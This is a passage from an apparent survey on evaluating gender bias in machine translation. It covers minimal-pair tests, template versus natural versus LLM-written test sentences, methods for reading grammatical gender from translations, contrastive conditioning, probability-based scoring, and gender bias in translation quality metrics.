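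Newer systems have the same tendency. In *Assumed Identities* (2025), Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues had six systems translate 9,805 English texts that mention an occupation without giving the person's gender. Their scores imply that about 96% of Google Translate's gendered translations into French were masculine, against about 83% for NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model from Meta. If a tester paired nouns drawn at random from the same occupations, the formula predicts flips in about 8% of pairs for Google Translate and 28% for NLLB-1.3B. NLLB-1.3B would therefore look more than three times as biased, even though its translations are closer to an even split.

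A flagged pair can also contain a masculine default that the program misses. One of the Russian pairs begins "i read about a psychologist who upgraded into becoming a m.d.", with *nurse* as the other noun. The psychologist is masculine in Russian and the nurse feminine, so the pair counts as a flip. But Russian past-tense verbs also show the speaker's gender. Google Translate began both translations with *Я читал*, the masculine form of "I read", although the English doesn't indicate whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The program didn't record this because it compares only the role nouns.

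This is easy to fix, since the tester already has all the translations. Counting the masculine and feminine nouns in every pair, flagged or not, shows whether the system defaults to one gender throughout. Prior Bias does the same for sentences without a gender cue, and *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* measures it on neutral versions of 1,582 WinoMT pairs.

### Real sentences, templates and sentences written by a language model

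Gonen and Webster's sentences are real writing, with lower-case letters and errors such as "a electrician". *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) gives the best measurement of how far templates are from real writing. Levy and colleagues wrote 14 grammatical patterns in which a pronoun refers to a person with a named profession, and searched Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 papers for matching sentences. The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences, with an average length of 30.6 words and a total vocabulary of 110,544 words. WinoMT's sentences average 14.3 words, with a total vocabulary of 1,868.

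There is some evidence that systems behave differently on longer and messier text. About 35% of the sentences in BUG have more than one pronoun. Levy and colleagues found that the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew with the number of pronouns, which a template with a single pronoun can't show.

The exact wording of a template can also affect the result. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, prompts about occupations, some taken from real sentences and some built from templates. On a measure of the model's certainty, results varied across templates with a standard deviation of about 0.08, more than twice the average difference between templates and real sentences. Choosing another template could therefore change the result more than switching to real text. GPT-2 was continuing text, not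 translating, but Farkas and Németh found that a capital letter and the Hungarian article *egy* also affected their translation results. Using thousands of different forum sentences partly protects against this, because no single wording dominates.

Templates give the tester much more control. In WinoMT, the tester knows whom the pronoun refers to because somebody wrote the sentence that way. Levy and colleagues had to rely on their patterns to work this out. When 17 people checked 1,700 of the sentences, they found that the person had been assigned the right gender in 85%. One error was in "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right", where *her* means Ann but the pattern attached it to the physician. Another was in "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", where *her* may refer to the captain or the ship.

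Real text is also unbalanced by gender. In BUG, 76% of the pronouns are masculine, so a system that made everyone masculine would get the gender right in about 76% of sentences, compared with about 47% on WinoMT. Levy and colleagues therefore also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences. Anyone who reports accuracy on the full set should report it separately for men and women.

The sentences in BUG are not minimal pairs, so a tester who wanted pairs would have to swap the pronouns. This takes some care in English because *her* corresponds to *him* in some sentences and to *his* in others. Gonen and Webster's substitutions avoid this problem because they change only the noun. But the words BERT substitutes can be grammatical and still suit the subject badly. In one of the pairs that flipped in all four languages, BERT replaced *mechanic* with *nurse* in a sentence about experience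 with hydraulic lifts. Sentences this strange lose some of the naturalness that justified using real text.

Changing one English word can also change more than the noun in the translation. In one French pair, the writer asks "should i ask the manager what the pay would be" before a flight. With *manager*, the French ends *avant de prendre l'avion* (before taking the plane), but with *secretary* it ends *avant mon départ* (before my departure). The gender comparison is still valid here, but the researcher has to read some of the pairs to check for such changes.

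The clearest problem with real text is that it covers too few occupations. Before writing their 9,805 texts, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tried to collect them by searching more than 250,000 texts from two large collections. They found usable texts for 43 of the 436 groups in the international classification of occupations they used, and these texts were repetitive. People write online about managers and nurses much more than about most other workers, so a test of rare occupations needs sentences written for it.

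Collections of real sentences with an unstated gender have also been small. Hackenbuchner and colleagues used 60 hand-filtered sentences, such as "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable." They wrote in December 2025 that no large set of this kind existed. In June 2026, Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues released a set of natural English sentences in *Explaining GAND*, meant for testing many systems and target languages.

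Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues instead had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write their texts. They collected about 22 for each occupation, divided evenly among short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Experts in gender studies and sociology then removed any text that was not fluent or that gave the gender away. Generating texts solves the coverage problem but makes them somewhat less natural. The texts are also not minimal pairs, because a text about a judge and a text about a miner differ in every sentence. They can show how often a system uses the masculine for judges, but not whether the word *judge* was the cause.

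Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, also relied on a language model, GPT-4, for most of their test set. The set tests translation from languages such as Turkish and Finnish into English, and its sentences are not minimal pairs either. After checking and editing, they had 3,436 sentences, and four annotators wrote another 514 about culturally specific situations.

Getting a language model to write real pairs is harder, because the model must change only one thing. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) asked Claude to translate each text using one gender for a person in it, and then, in a fresh session, to rewrite the translation with only that gender changed. A newer version of Claude checked a tenth of the data and found that gender was the only difference in 98.38% of the Portuguese pairs, but in only 86.75% of the Icelandic ones. These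 pairs are on the target side, but source-side pairs would run the same risk of unintended changes.

Filandrianos and colleagues read about 100 of the rejected pairs and concluded that most were fine, because the checker had objected to adjectives and other words that have to agree with the noun. That probably holds for most of the eleven languages. For Icelandic, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives a better explanation, which is that few Icelandic job titles have both a masculine and a feminine form. The Icelandic word for *professor* has no feminine form, so the model wrote "Mr" before the noun in one version and "Mrs" in the other. A better prompt can't fix this, because Icelandic doesn't have both forms of the word.

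*FairQE* (2026) uses several language-model agents to write gender-reversed versions of a translation, with instructions to replace only the gender-related words that another agent has already found. Such instructions reduce unwanted changes but don't eliminate them, as the need for a checker in *GAMBIT+* suggests.

It is safer to have the model write one sentence and an ordinary program swap the word. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024), which tests translation from English into Chinese, comes close to this. It uses 538 real sentences from an online dictionary and 2,578 written by GPT-3.5, which are longer and more varied. In each sentence, the words for the person and the matching pronouns are slots that a program can fill. The model cannot change the rest of the sentence, so a person only has to check that each new word makes sense in its slot.

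## Reading the gender of the translated word

Once a system has translated the pairs, the tester has to find the role noun in each translation and record its gender. Anyone who reads Italian can do this for 50 sentences in a few minutes. But WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, and testing a dozen systems produces more than 46,000 translations per language, so researchers use a program, some of whose mistakes look the same in the results as gender bias in the translation system.

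### Alignment and morphological analysis

Stanovsky and colleagues devised the usual procedure in 2019, and *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* still used it in November 2026. One of its examples is "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." ChatGPT's Italian translation of July 2026 begins "Il cuoco ha preparato una zuppa per la governante".

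1. WinoMT specifies which English word to check, here *housekeeper*, and which gender the pronoun gives it, here masculine.
2. A word-alignment program, fast_align, matches the words of the two sentences. It has no dictionary. It learns from the whole set of translations which Italian words tend to appear with a given English word, and so links *housekeeper* to *governante*.
3. A morphological analyser, a program that labels the grammatical features of words, gives the gender of *governante*. For Italian, researchers generally use the free software library spaCy. The noun has the same form for men and women, so the evidence is the article *la*, and the label should be feminine.
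4. A script compares the label with the expected gender. They differ, so the translation counts as an error.

The article is good evidence of a noun's gender in the Romance languages. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* compared the gender of the article with that of the noun in Italian, Spanish and French translations from three models, and the two agreed in 97.4% to 100% of cases. The comparison covered only 56.5% to 70% of the translations, because it left out nouns with one form for both genders and sentences in which the program couldn't find the noun or its article. German articles help less because, for example, *der* is masculine in *der Arzt* (the male doctor) but feminine in *mit der Ärztin* (with the female doctor).

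### When a step fails

If fast_align had linked *housekeeper* to *cuoco*, the male cook, the analyser would have returned "masculine" and the translation would have counted as correct, with no sign of the mistake in the results.

The original check of WinoMT, in which the program agreed with native speakers 87% of the time, included errors of this kind. That accuracy is enough to detect a gap of 20 points between two groups of sentences, but it is much less useful for counting rare flips. Suppose a system makes every noun masculine and the program misreads 5% of them as feminine. No pair flips, but the program would be expected to report flips in 9.5% of pairs, from the formula 2f(1 − f) with f = 0.05. Gonen and Webster's program must have misread far fewer nouns than that, since it flagged only 1.5% to 2.5% of pairs. Annotators still rejected most of those, so a person should read every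 reported flip when flips are rare.

At other times the program finds no gender. The article may be *l'*, which Italian and French use for both genders, or the translation may not mention the person. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, give the example of a system that translated "hairdresser" as "hair salon".

A tester can leave these unknown cases out or count them as errors. Kocmi and colleagues, who ran WinoMT on the entries to an annual translation competition, saw a problem with each choice. If unknown cases are left out, each system is scored on a different set of sentences, depending on how well it translates. Counting them as errors penalises a system for the analyser's failures. Kocmi and colleagues followed the original WinoMT procedure and counted the unknown cases as errors.

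Manna and colleagues did the same in their 2026 tests of three language models translating from English into Italian. The last two columns of the table show the models' gender accuracy recalculated under other assumptions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No gender found | Accuracy, unknowns as errors | Accuracy, unknowns left out | Accuracy if every unknown were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
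| Llama2 | 9.4 | 48.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| TowerBase | 10.3 | 47.4 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| TowerInstruct | 12.8 | 58.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 |

TowerInstruct comes first in every column, but its lead over Llama2 is 9.7 points when unknowns count as errors and about 13 points otherwise. The published accuracies can be reproduced only if WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences count as errors however they are translated, which lowers each model's accuracy by another three or four points.

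Unknown genders lower Minimal Pair Accuracy more than accuracy on single translations, because a pair counts as wrong if either translation is unknown. With 12.8% of translations unknown, a system that translated everything perfectly would score between 74% and 87%, depending on how often both translations in a pair were unknown. Prior Bias has no correct answer to compare with, so Manna and colleagues calculate it only from translations with a detected gender.

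Some evidence suggests that unknowns rarely change the overall results. The word-matching program in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) also missed some translations. When the researchers judged those by hand, gender accuracy changed by 0.23 to 2.89 points.

Gender was harder to identify in Russian in 2020. Kocmi and colleagues give about 13% unknown for Russian, against 1.3% to 1.8% for Czech, German and Polish. The Russian total would be about 26% if the percentages work the same way as the Czech ones. The average Czech system had 90 unknowns in 3,418 sentences, or 2.6%, which is the sum of the 1.33% given for men and the 1.30% for women. Every system scored below 50% in Russian, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the unknowns were partly responsible.

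Czech and Polish started out little better, with the gender of 10% to 15% of the translated words unknown. Kocmi and colleagues then listed the most common translations of each role noun in all its grammatical cases, and used the analyser only for words whose gender the list didn't settle. In a check of 300 translations, the improved program matched native speakers' judgments 96.3% of the time in Czech and 98.8% in Polish. For the words left to the analyser, it matched them only 64.3% of the time in Czech and 78.7% in Polish. Word lists need proofreading too, since the extract that Kocmi and colleagues print swaps the Czech masculine and feminine forms for "chef".

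### When grammatical gender misleads

An analyser reports the grammatical gender of a noun, but the tester wants to know which gender the translation gives the person. These can differ for fixed-gender nouns such as the German *Wache* (guard) and the French *victime* (victim), which are feminine whatever the person's gender. If a tester swaps *he* for *she* and the system writes *die Wache* both times, the program records a failed pair, although both translations are correct. If the source doesn't specify the person's gender, the program counts *die Wache* as evidence that the system prefers the feminine.

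*Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) points out that German also has job titles that are grammatically feminine but can refer to anybody, such as *Pflegekraft* (care worker) and *Fachperson* (specialist). If a system translates "nurse" as *Pflegekraft*, it leaves the person's gender open. But a parser labels the noun feminine, so the tester records a female nurse, and the neutral translation looks like a stereotype effect.

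Nouns with one form for both genders are difficult to score. The French *l'artiste* leaves the artist's gender open, which is ideal when the source is ambiguous. The usual procedure will probably find no gender in it and count an error if the source has a gender cue. Kocmi and colleagues counted the Czech *vedoucí* (supervisor), which also has one form, as correct every time. The same kind of word can therefore lose a system a point in one study and gain it one in another.

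Russian speakers also use the masculine noun *врач* (doctor) for a woman because the feminine *врачиха* sounds rude, as Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*. The verb may then be the only word that shows her gender, as the feminine verb does in *врач сказала* (the doctor said). A program that checks only the noun marks this normal Russian sentence as an error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore added information to WinoMT on which professions have masculine nouns that are also used for women.

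Polish role nouns also often lack a feminine form. Kocmi and colleagues found no feminine form in a standard dictionary for 16 of WinoMT's role nouns, including *mechanic* and *surgeon*. They accepted *pani* (Ms) before the masculine noun as feminine, but the systems expressed the feminine for such words in only 1.5% of translations.

A translation can get the correct gender label and still be bad. For a male housekeeper, the correct answer under this scoring is *il governante*, which in ordinary Italian means a man who governs a country.

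### Contrastive conditioning

Vamvas and Sennrich developed contrastive conditioning, a method that needs no aligner, analyser or word list. A second translation model, the evaluator, calculates how probable the finished translation is given each of two versions of the English sentence. Vamvas and Sennrich used the method to study how training a model on another model's translations affects its errors, but it works on the output of any system, including commercial ones.

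Their example is "The assistant asked the doctor if she needs any help", where *she* refers to the doctor. The tester first translates the sentence with the system under test. The tester then makes two copies of the English, one with "[female] doctor" and one with "[male] doctor". For each copy, the evaluator assigns a probability to every piece of the translation, and the average is the score for that copy. The two scores combine into one:

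score = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Here "correct" is the score with the inserted word that agrees with the pronoun, and "incorrect" is the score with the other inserted word. A value above 0.5 means that the translation fits the right gender better. Vamvas and Sennrich wrote six German translations by hand to show how this works.

| How the German renders "the doctor" | With [female] | With [male] | Score |
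|---|---|---|---|
| *die Ärztin* (feminine) | .794 | .745 | .516 |
| *die Doktorin* (feminine) | .645 | .599 | .519 |
| *den Arzt* (masculine) | .765 | .814 | .484 |
| *den Doktor* (masculine) | .668 | .710 | .485 |
| *die ärztliche Fachperson* (neutral) | .404 | .393 | .507 |
| left out | .610 | .607 | .501 |

All scores are close to 0.5 because most of the German words are equally likely with either doctor, and the average includes all of them. The meaningful difference is between scores above and below 0.5. *Doktorin* gets much lower probabilities than *Ärztin*, but its final score is almost the same because the word's rarity lowers both averages.

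The neutral translation scores .507, so a strict cut-off at 0.5 would count it as feminine. Vamvas and Sennrich treat scores near 0.5 as uncertain. Within each gender, they rank the translations by distance from 0.5 and give the most distant the most weight. One of their real translations used *die Wache* for a female guard. It scored .57 with [female] and .56 with [male], which correctly suggests the word leaves the gender open. A morphological analyser would have labelled it feminine.

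To validate the method, two language professionals judged up to 200 translations in each language. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method matched their judgments.

| Method | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and morphological analysis | 86.3 | 75.5 |
| Contrastive conditioning | 92.7 | 72.7 |
| Contrastive conditioning, weighted | 97.6 | 78.2 |

The fair comparison is between the first two rows, because the weighting reduces the influence of difficult translations only for the new method. In those rows, contrastive conditioning was clearly better in German and slightly worse in Russian.

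The Russian figures mean little, because the two professionals often disagreed with each other, so a program couldn't consistently agree with both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .20 for Russian and .95 for German. Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that Russian speakers differ widely over whether a masculine job title can refer to a woman.

The German standard is also less reliable than .95 suggests. Vamvas and Sennrich compared their annotators' labels with those Stanovsky and colleagues collected for the same translations in 2019, and kappa was only .27 for one annotator and .30 for the other. The low agreement may be due to the two studies wording the question differently, but it makes the 87% agreement in the original WinoMT check less certain.

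Vamvas and Sennrich left out sentences without a gender cue, because these have no correct gender. A tester could use the formula on them by putting the score with [female] in the numerator, so that a result above 0.5 means feminine. Vamvas and Sennrich did not validate that version against human judgement, so it needs a check by hand. The method also depends on a good evaluator, and a comparison of systems needs the same one throughout. When Vamvas and Sennrich tried different evaluators, the ranking of 27 models hardly changed in German (a rank correlation of .99) and changed somewhat more in Russian (.88).

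### People and language models as annotators

Words other than the role noun can also mark a person's gender, and they don't always agree. In an example from *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), somebody says "you're still dry, you're just being nice." The Italian translation describes the same person as *asciutta* (dry), which is feminine, and *bravo* (nice), which is masculine.

ConGA, short for Contextual Gender Annotation, is a set of rules for marking gender by hand. In the English, each mention of a person gets M, F or A (ambiguous), based on context. In the Italian, only words whose form shows gender get a tag, so *sensibili* (sensitive) gets none. A masculine form gets M even if the writer may have meant it generically. Numbers identify the people, so A1 in the English and F1 in the Italian refer to the same person.

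Comparing the two sets of tags separates errors from preferences. If an F in the English becomes an M in the Italian, the translation is wrong. If an A becomes an M or an F, it counts towards a preference, which Rescigno and colleagues call bias. TowerInstruct translated people of ambiguous gender as masculine 215 times and as feminine 35 times. It gave only eight people the wrong gender, all of them women. One linguist did all the annotation, so it isn't clear how closely a second would have agreed.

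In most languages, people agree well on such labels. In Kocmi and colleagues' check, the two Czech annotators agreed 96.3% of the time and the two Polish annotators 98.6%. In *EuroGEST* (2025), pairs of translators checked labels on sentences in 15 languages and disagreed on 3%, with an average kappa of .81.

A language model can replace the aligner. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Claude Sonnet 4 copied the occupation and its article out of each Spanish or French translation, or wrote "missing" if it found no occupation. It was right 95.5% of the time in a check of 100 sentences. The researchers then took the gender from the article, or from the ending of the noun where the article was *l'*, which keeps the decision about gender simple enough to inspect.

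*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) tested language models on a harder task, which was to decide whether a translation is neutral about everyone it mentions or gives at least one person a gender. The models had to mark the relevant phrases before answering. On 1,000 translations that people had already labelled, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 85%. GPT-4o did best in Spanish (96%) and worst in Greek and German (89% each). Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but testers should measure the accuracy of the model they use in each language.

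Broader questions get less reliable answers. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) compared a language model's scores for English to Polish translations with a person's. The correlation was .766 for completeness but only .141 for linguistic correctness. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested general error marking on 70 language pairs and found both people and models unreliable in most settings. Asking a model for the noun, its article and its gender is safer than asking for an overall judgement of bias.

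### Checking a sample by hand

Whichever method reads the gender, a tester can measure its accuracy in an afternoon or two.

1. Draw 100 translations at random for each system and language, and another 50 from those in which the program found no gender. If the test produced only a few flips, add all of them.
2. Show the annotators the English role noun and the translation, but hide the program's label and the name of the system.
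3. Ask two native speakers to work separately and choose one of the four labels that Vamvas and Sennrich used: male, female, neutral or ambiguous, and too badly translated to tell. They should judge what the noun and its article convey about the person, whatever the grammatical gender, and ignore pronouns. Vamvas and Sennrich's guidelines give the example "The actress looked at himself in the mirror", where the right label is female. In Russian, record the gender of the verb separately.
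4. Calculate how often the two annotators agree before they discuss anything. If kappa is as low as it was for Russian, revise the guidelines or treat the results for that language as uncertain. Then have a third person settle the disagreements, as Kocmi and colleagues did.
5. Compare the program's labels with the final human ones, separately for masculine and feminine nouns. A program that misses a tenth of the feminine forms and none of the masculine ones will make a fair system look biased.
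6. Put any noun that causes repeated errors on a word list and run the program again. Then check it on a fresh sample, because the program now has the answers to the old one.
7. Report the agreement with its margin of error, the share of unknowns, and the score with unknowns both counted as errors and left out. If the program agrees with people on 90 of 100 translations, its true rate of agreement is probably between 84% and 96%. With 400 translations, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%.

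## Scoring two ready-made translations instead

Testers need aligners, analysers and annotators because a system translates each source in its own words. A target-side pair removes this need, because the tester supplies both translations and only checks which one the model gives a higher probability.

"The professor gave a lecture" can be translated into Italian as *Il professore ha tenuto una lezione* or *La professoressa ha tenuto una lezione*. The English doesn't specify the professor's gender, so a higher score for the first translation shows a preference for the masculine. If the previous sentence had called the professor *she*, scoring the masculine translation higher would be an error.

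### How the score works

The piece-by-piece probabilities that a model uses to write a translation can also score one that it would never write. The usual score is the average of their logarithms:

score(Y | X) = (1 / |Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

X is the source, Y is the translation and |Y| is the number of pieces in Y. The logarithm is 0 when a piece is certain and falls as the piece becomes less likely, so the system prefers the translation whose score is nearer to 0. Dividing by |Y| keeps long translations from scoring worse just because they have more pieces.

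The division has a side effect on gender pairs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model gives *il* a probability of 0.6 and *la* 0.3. It treats *professore* as one piece, with a probability of 0.9, and *professoressa* as two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. The other four words get 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 in both sentences. The last two rows repeat the calculation with both articles at 0.45.

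| Translation | Sum of logarithms | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Il professore …*, *il* at 0.6 | −1.74 | 6 | −0.29 |
| *La professoressa …*, *la* at 0.3 | −2.49 | 7 | −0.36 |
| *Il professore …*, *il* at 0.45 | −2.03 | 6 | −0.34 |
| *La professoressa …*, *la* at 0.45 | −2.08 | 7 | −0.30 |

In the first two rows, the masculine translation has both the higher sum and the higher average. In the last two, the model gives both articles the same probability, yet the feminine translation has the higher average because its extra piece is easy to predict. Feminine job titles are often longer, so a tester should calculate both figures and distrust any pair where they favor different translations.

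### LingEval97 and what it made possible

Researchers had already compared probabilities in this way for language models. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) applied the method to translation. Its test suite, LingEval97, has about 97,000 pairs for English to German. A program made each pair by inserting one error into the human German translation of one of 22,191 news sentences. The 13 types of error include wrong agreement, missing negation and misspelt names.

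One type of error concerns grammatical gender, not the gender of people. The program changes *des amerikanischen Kongresses* (of the American Congress) to *der amerikanischen Kongresses*, which is wrong because *Kongress* is masculine. The best system that Sennrich tested scored the correct version higher in 98.7% of such pairs. Sennrich put the human ceiling at 99.4%, since a few of the inserted "errors" are acceptable German.

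The tester already knows which word differs, so the output needs no parsing and no translation ends up with an unknown gender. The method also detects differences that overall quality scores hide. Sennrich trained three models that split words into pieces in different ways. Their scores on a standard measure of overlap with human translations were close, at 26.7, 26.2 and 26.0 on the 2016 news test. But when more than 15 words separated a subject from its verb, the models scored the correct verb higher 90.7%, 82.3% and 85.2% of the time. For gender, the gap between the two scores shows how strongly a system prefers one form, while a single translated sentence shows only which form it chose.

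However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities. Services such as Google Translate normally return only a translation, which is why contrastive conditioning uses a second model for scoring. Someone also has to write both translations well.

Sennrich also warned that the system may write a translation that is neither of the two the test compares. In one pair, the human translator had put the object first, *Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski* (Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half). One model scored this at −0.551 and the version with an incorrect plural verb higher, at −0.507, so it failed. The model's own translation, with the subject first and the verb correct, scored −0.046.

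Others raised the same objection. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, preferred to write only 108 sentences and have people judge the actual translations. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) uses scored pairs for German pronouns, but notes that the scores show only that one translation is more probable than the other. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) rejects scoring because translation means generating text. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still relies on scored pairs, and converts a test set designed for generated translations into pairs.

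### Errors that the system never makes

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading the scores can be by testing for two errors that English–German systems practically never make. The first is vague language, which they produced by replacing a random noun in a correct translation with *Ding* (thing), so that the Prague stock exchange, for example, falls "towards thing" instead of towards the close of trading. The second is hypercorrection, which means using a genitive where standard German has a dative, as in *seit des Tags* for *seit dem Tag* (since the day). In a sound test, models should prefer the correct version nearly every time.

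For comparison, they tested two errors that systems do make, dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause. They made each test twice, once from human translations and once from translations by Amazon, DeepL, Google and Microsoft.

The tests covered two kinds of model. The ordinary models learned from 42.9 million human-translated sentence pairs. The distilled models, about a fifth of the size, learned from the ordinary models' translations of the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the correct version scored higher, averaged over three models of each kind.

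| Error tested | Ordinary, human text | Ordinary, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

Taken literally, the 94.7% means that a distilled model would write *Ding* for about one noun in nineteen, and the 91.2% means that it would get about one genitive in eleven wrong. Neither happens in its translations, so these are false positives. These false positives nearly disappear when the scored text is machine-written. The errors that systems do make still show up, though less often than with human text.

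The scores for one sentence show where the false positives come from. The source is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", and the model is distilled.

| German for "the committee … on the appointment" | Score |
|---|---|
| *der Ausschuss … über die Ernennung* (the model's own translation) | −0.09 |
| *das Gremium … über die Personalie* (human translation) | −3.61 |
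| *das Gremium … über die Ding* | −2.34 |
| *der Ausschuss … über die Ding* | −1.25 |

*Personalie* is good German, but the model gives it an even lower probability than *Ding* and would normally write neither. The test forces a choice between two sentences that are both very unlike what the model would produce, so the result is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The problem is worst in distilled models because their training data contained no human-written German, but it also affects stronger systems. A much stronger one, a combination of several models from 2019, failed 5.8% of the genitive pairs built on human text and none of those built on machine text.

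Vamvas and Sennrich recommend using machine-written pairs to predict what a system will write, along with evidence from a more natural setting. They would keep human-written pairs for testing how a model handles unusual text, such as when it has to complete a sentence that a translator has half typed. *A baseline revisited* (2022) follows the advice about extra evidence by adding human ratings to its pronoun scores.

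Part of the improvement may come from easier sentences. The genitive test shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635 because machine translations often avoid the construction. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this, since systems can't get a construction wrong when they avoid it.

The machine translation used in a gender test should come from a system other than the one being tested. A model will almost always score its own best translation above the same sentence with the gender changed, so the comparison would add nothing to what its output already shows.

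### Gender pairs, scored and translated

Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024) compared the two methods on gender in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* They used sentences about people in various professions, each with a masculine and a feminine translation. Only the preceding sentence gives the person's gender, and only one of the two models was given that sentence. They scored the pairs, then had the models translate the same sentences and looked for the words that distinguish the two versions. The table gives percentages for English to German.

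| Person | Earlier sentence | Right gender scored higher | Right gender written | Wrong gender written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | not shown | 92.0 | 71.1 | 5.6 |
| Woman | not shown | 16.4 | 4.9 | 66.7 |
| Man | shown | 91.5 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
| Woman | shown | 47.1 | 22.9 | 47.8 |

The remaining translations contained neither set of words. Without the earlier sentence, the model has no cue to the gender, so the gap between 92.0 and 16.4 reflects a strong masculine preference. The translations show the same preference.

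The scores understate that preference. For sentences about women, scoring favoured the feminine translation 16% of the time without the earlier sentence and 47% with it. When the models produced their own translations, only 7% and 32% of those that showed either gender were feminine. For men, the two methods agree to within about a percentage point. A tester who relied on the scores would have identified the direction of the preference correctly but considerably overestimated how fairly the models translate sentences about women. Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling many translations of a sentence and measuring how much their genders vary.

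Gete and Etchegoyhen also scored Basque-to-Spanish pairs in which neither the sentence nor the one before it gives the gender. Their model got 50% right overall, the same as chance, but it got 90% right for men and 10% for women. When they added the previous sentence, which came from the same parliamentary debates, the split widened to 98% and 2%.

### Why a difference in probability can still mean something

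*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why comparing probabilities within minimal pairs is informative despite false positives. Some linguists have argued that probabilities are nearly useless for judging language, because a probable sentence can be ungrammatical and an improbable one grammatical.

In their account, two things determine how probable a sentence is, namely how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the wording follows the grammar. If errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, then roughly:

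P(correct sentence) ≈ P(message)

P(the same sentence with one error) ≈ P(message) × a small chance of that error

The probability of the message appears in both lines, so it cancels when the tester compares them, leaving only the effect of the error. If the messages differ, their probabilities also affect the comparison. Hu and colleagues' example is "Cordelia went to the store herself" against the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A good model may assign the second a higher probability simply because people write *he* far more often than *Cordelia*.

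The theory predicts that the two probabilities in a pair rise and fall together, but less closely the more the two messages differ. It also predicts that the difference between the probabilities correlates with the difference in human ratings of the sentences, and that probability does a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are unpaired. Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs with four language models. Most of them held, although the Chinese ratings didn't show the expected weakening as the messages diverged. The English models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. But on unpaired sentences, no way of using the probabilities scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

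These experiments involved neither translation nor gender, and the reasoning works differently for a gender pair. *Il professore* and *la professoressa* are equally grammatical, and their messages differ only in the professor's gender. Hu and colleagues want the message's effect on the score to cancel out, but here the tester wants to measure it. If the source has no gender cue, a higher score for *il professore* means that the model assigns a higher probability to a male professor, provided that the feminine word isn't simply rare or awkward.

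Hu and colleagues' theory is compatible with Vamvas and Sennrich's results because the two support different claims. The theory justifies treating the gap within a well-matched pair as a fact about the model, but it doesn't estimate how often the model will write either form. Inferring that frequency from the gap failed with *Ding* and, more mildly, in Gete and Etchegoyhen's sentences about women.

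### Testing the programs that grade translations

Target-side pairs can also test quality estimation metrics, which score a translation against its source without using a human translation. Developers use these metrics to compare systems, filter training data and choose among candidate translations. Since the metrics can score any translation, the tester doesn't need access to probabilities.

*GAMBIT+*, by Filandrianos and colleagues, is the largest test of this kind. It takes the ambiguous occupation texts of Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, adds Turkish and Finnish versions, and pairs each text with a masculine and a feminine translation in eleven languages. In one Italian pair, the same lecture on quantum mechanics is given by *Il Professore* in one version and *La Professoressa* in the other. Removing texts whose two versions were identical in any language left 8,771 texts for each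 of 33 language pairs, or 289,443 comparisons. A fair metric would give both versions about the same score.

The average difference between the two versions was statistically significant for all ten metrics in every language, and overall the metrics tended to score the masculine version higher. The difference varied with the occupation in a familiar way. The ten occupations with the strongest masculine tilt, including ships' engineers, plumbers and car mechanics, had average differences of 15.4% to 18.0% of the metric's range. Models, child care workers and midwives were among the ten with the strongest feminine tilt, but their differences were only 0.8% to 7.2%.

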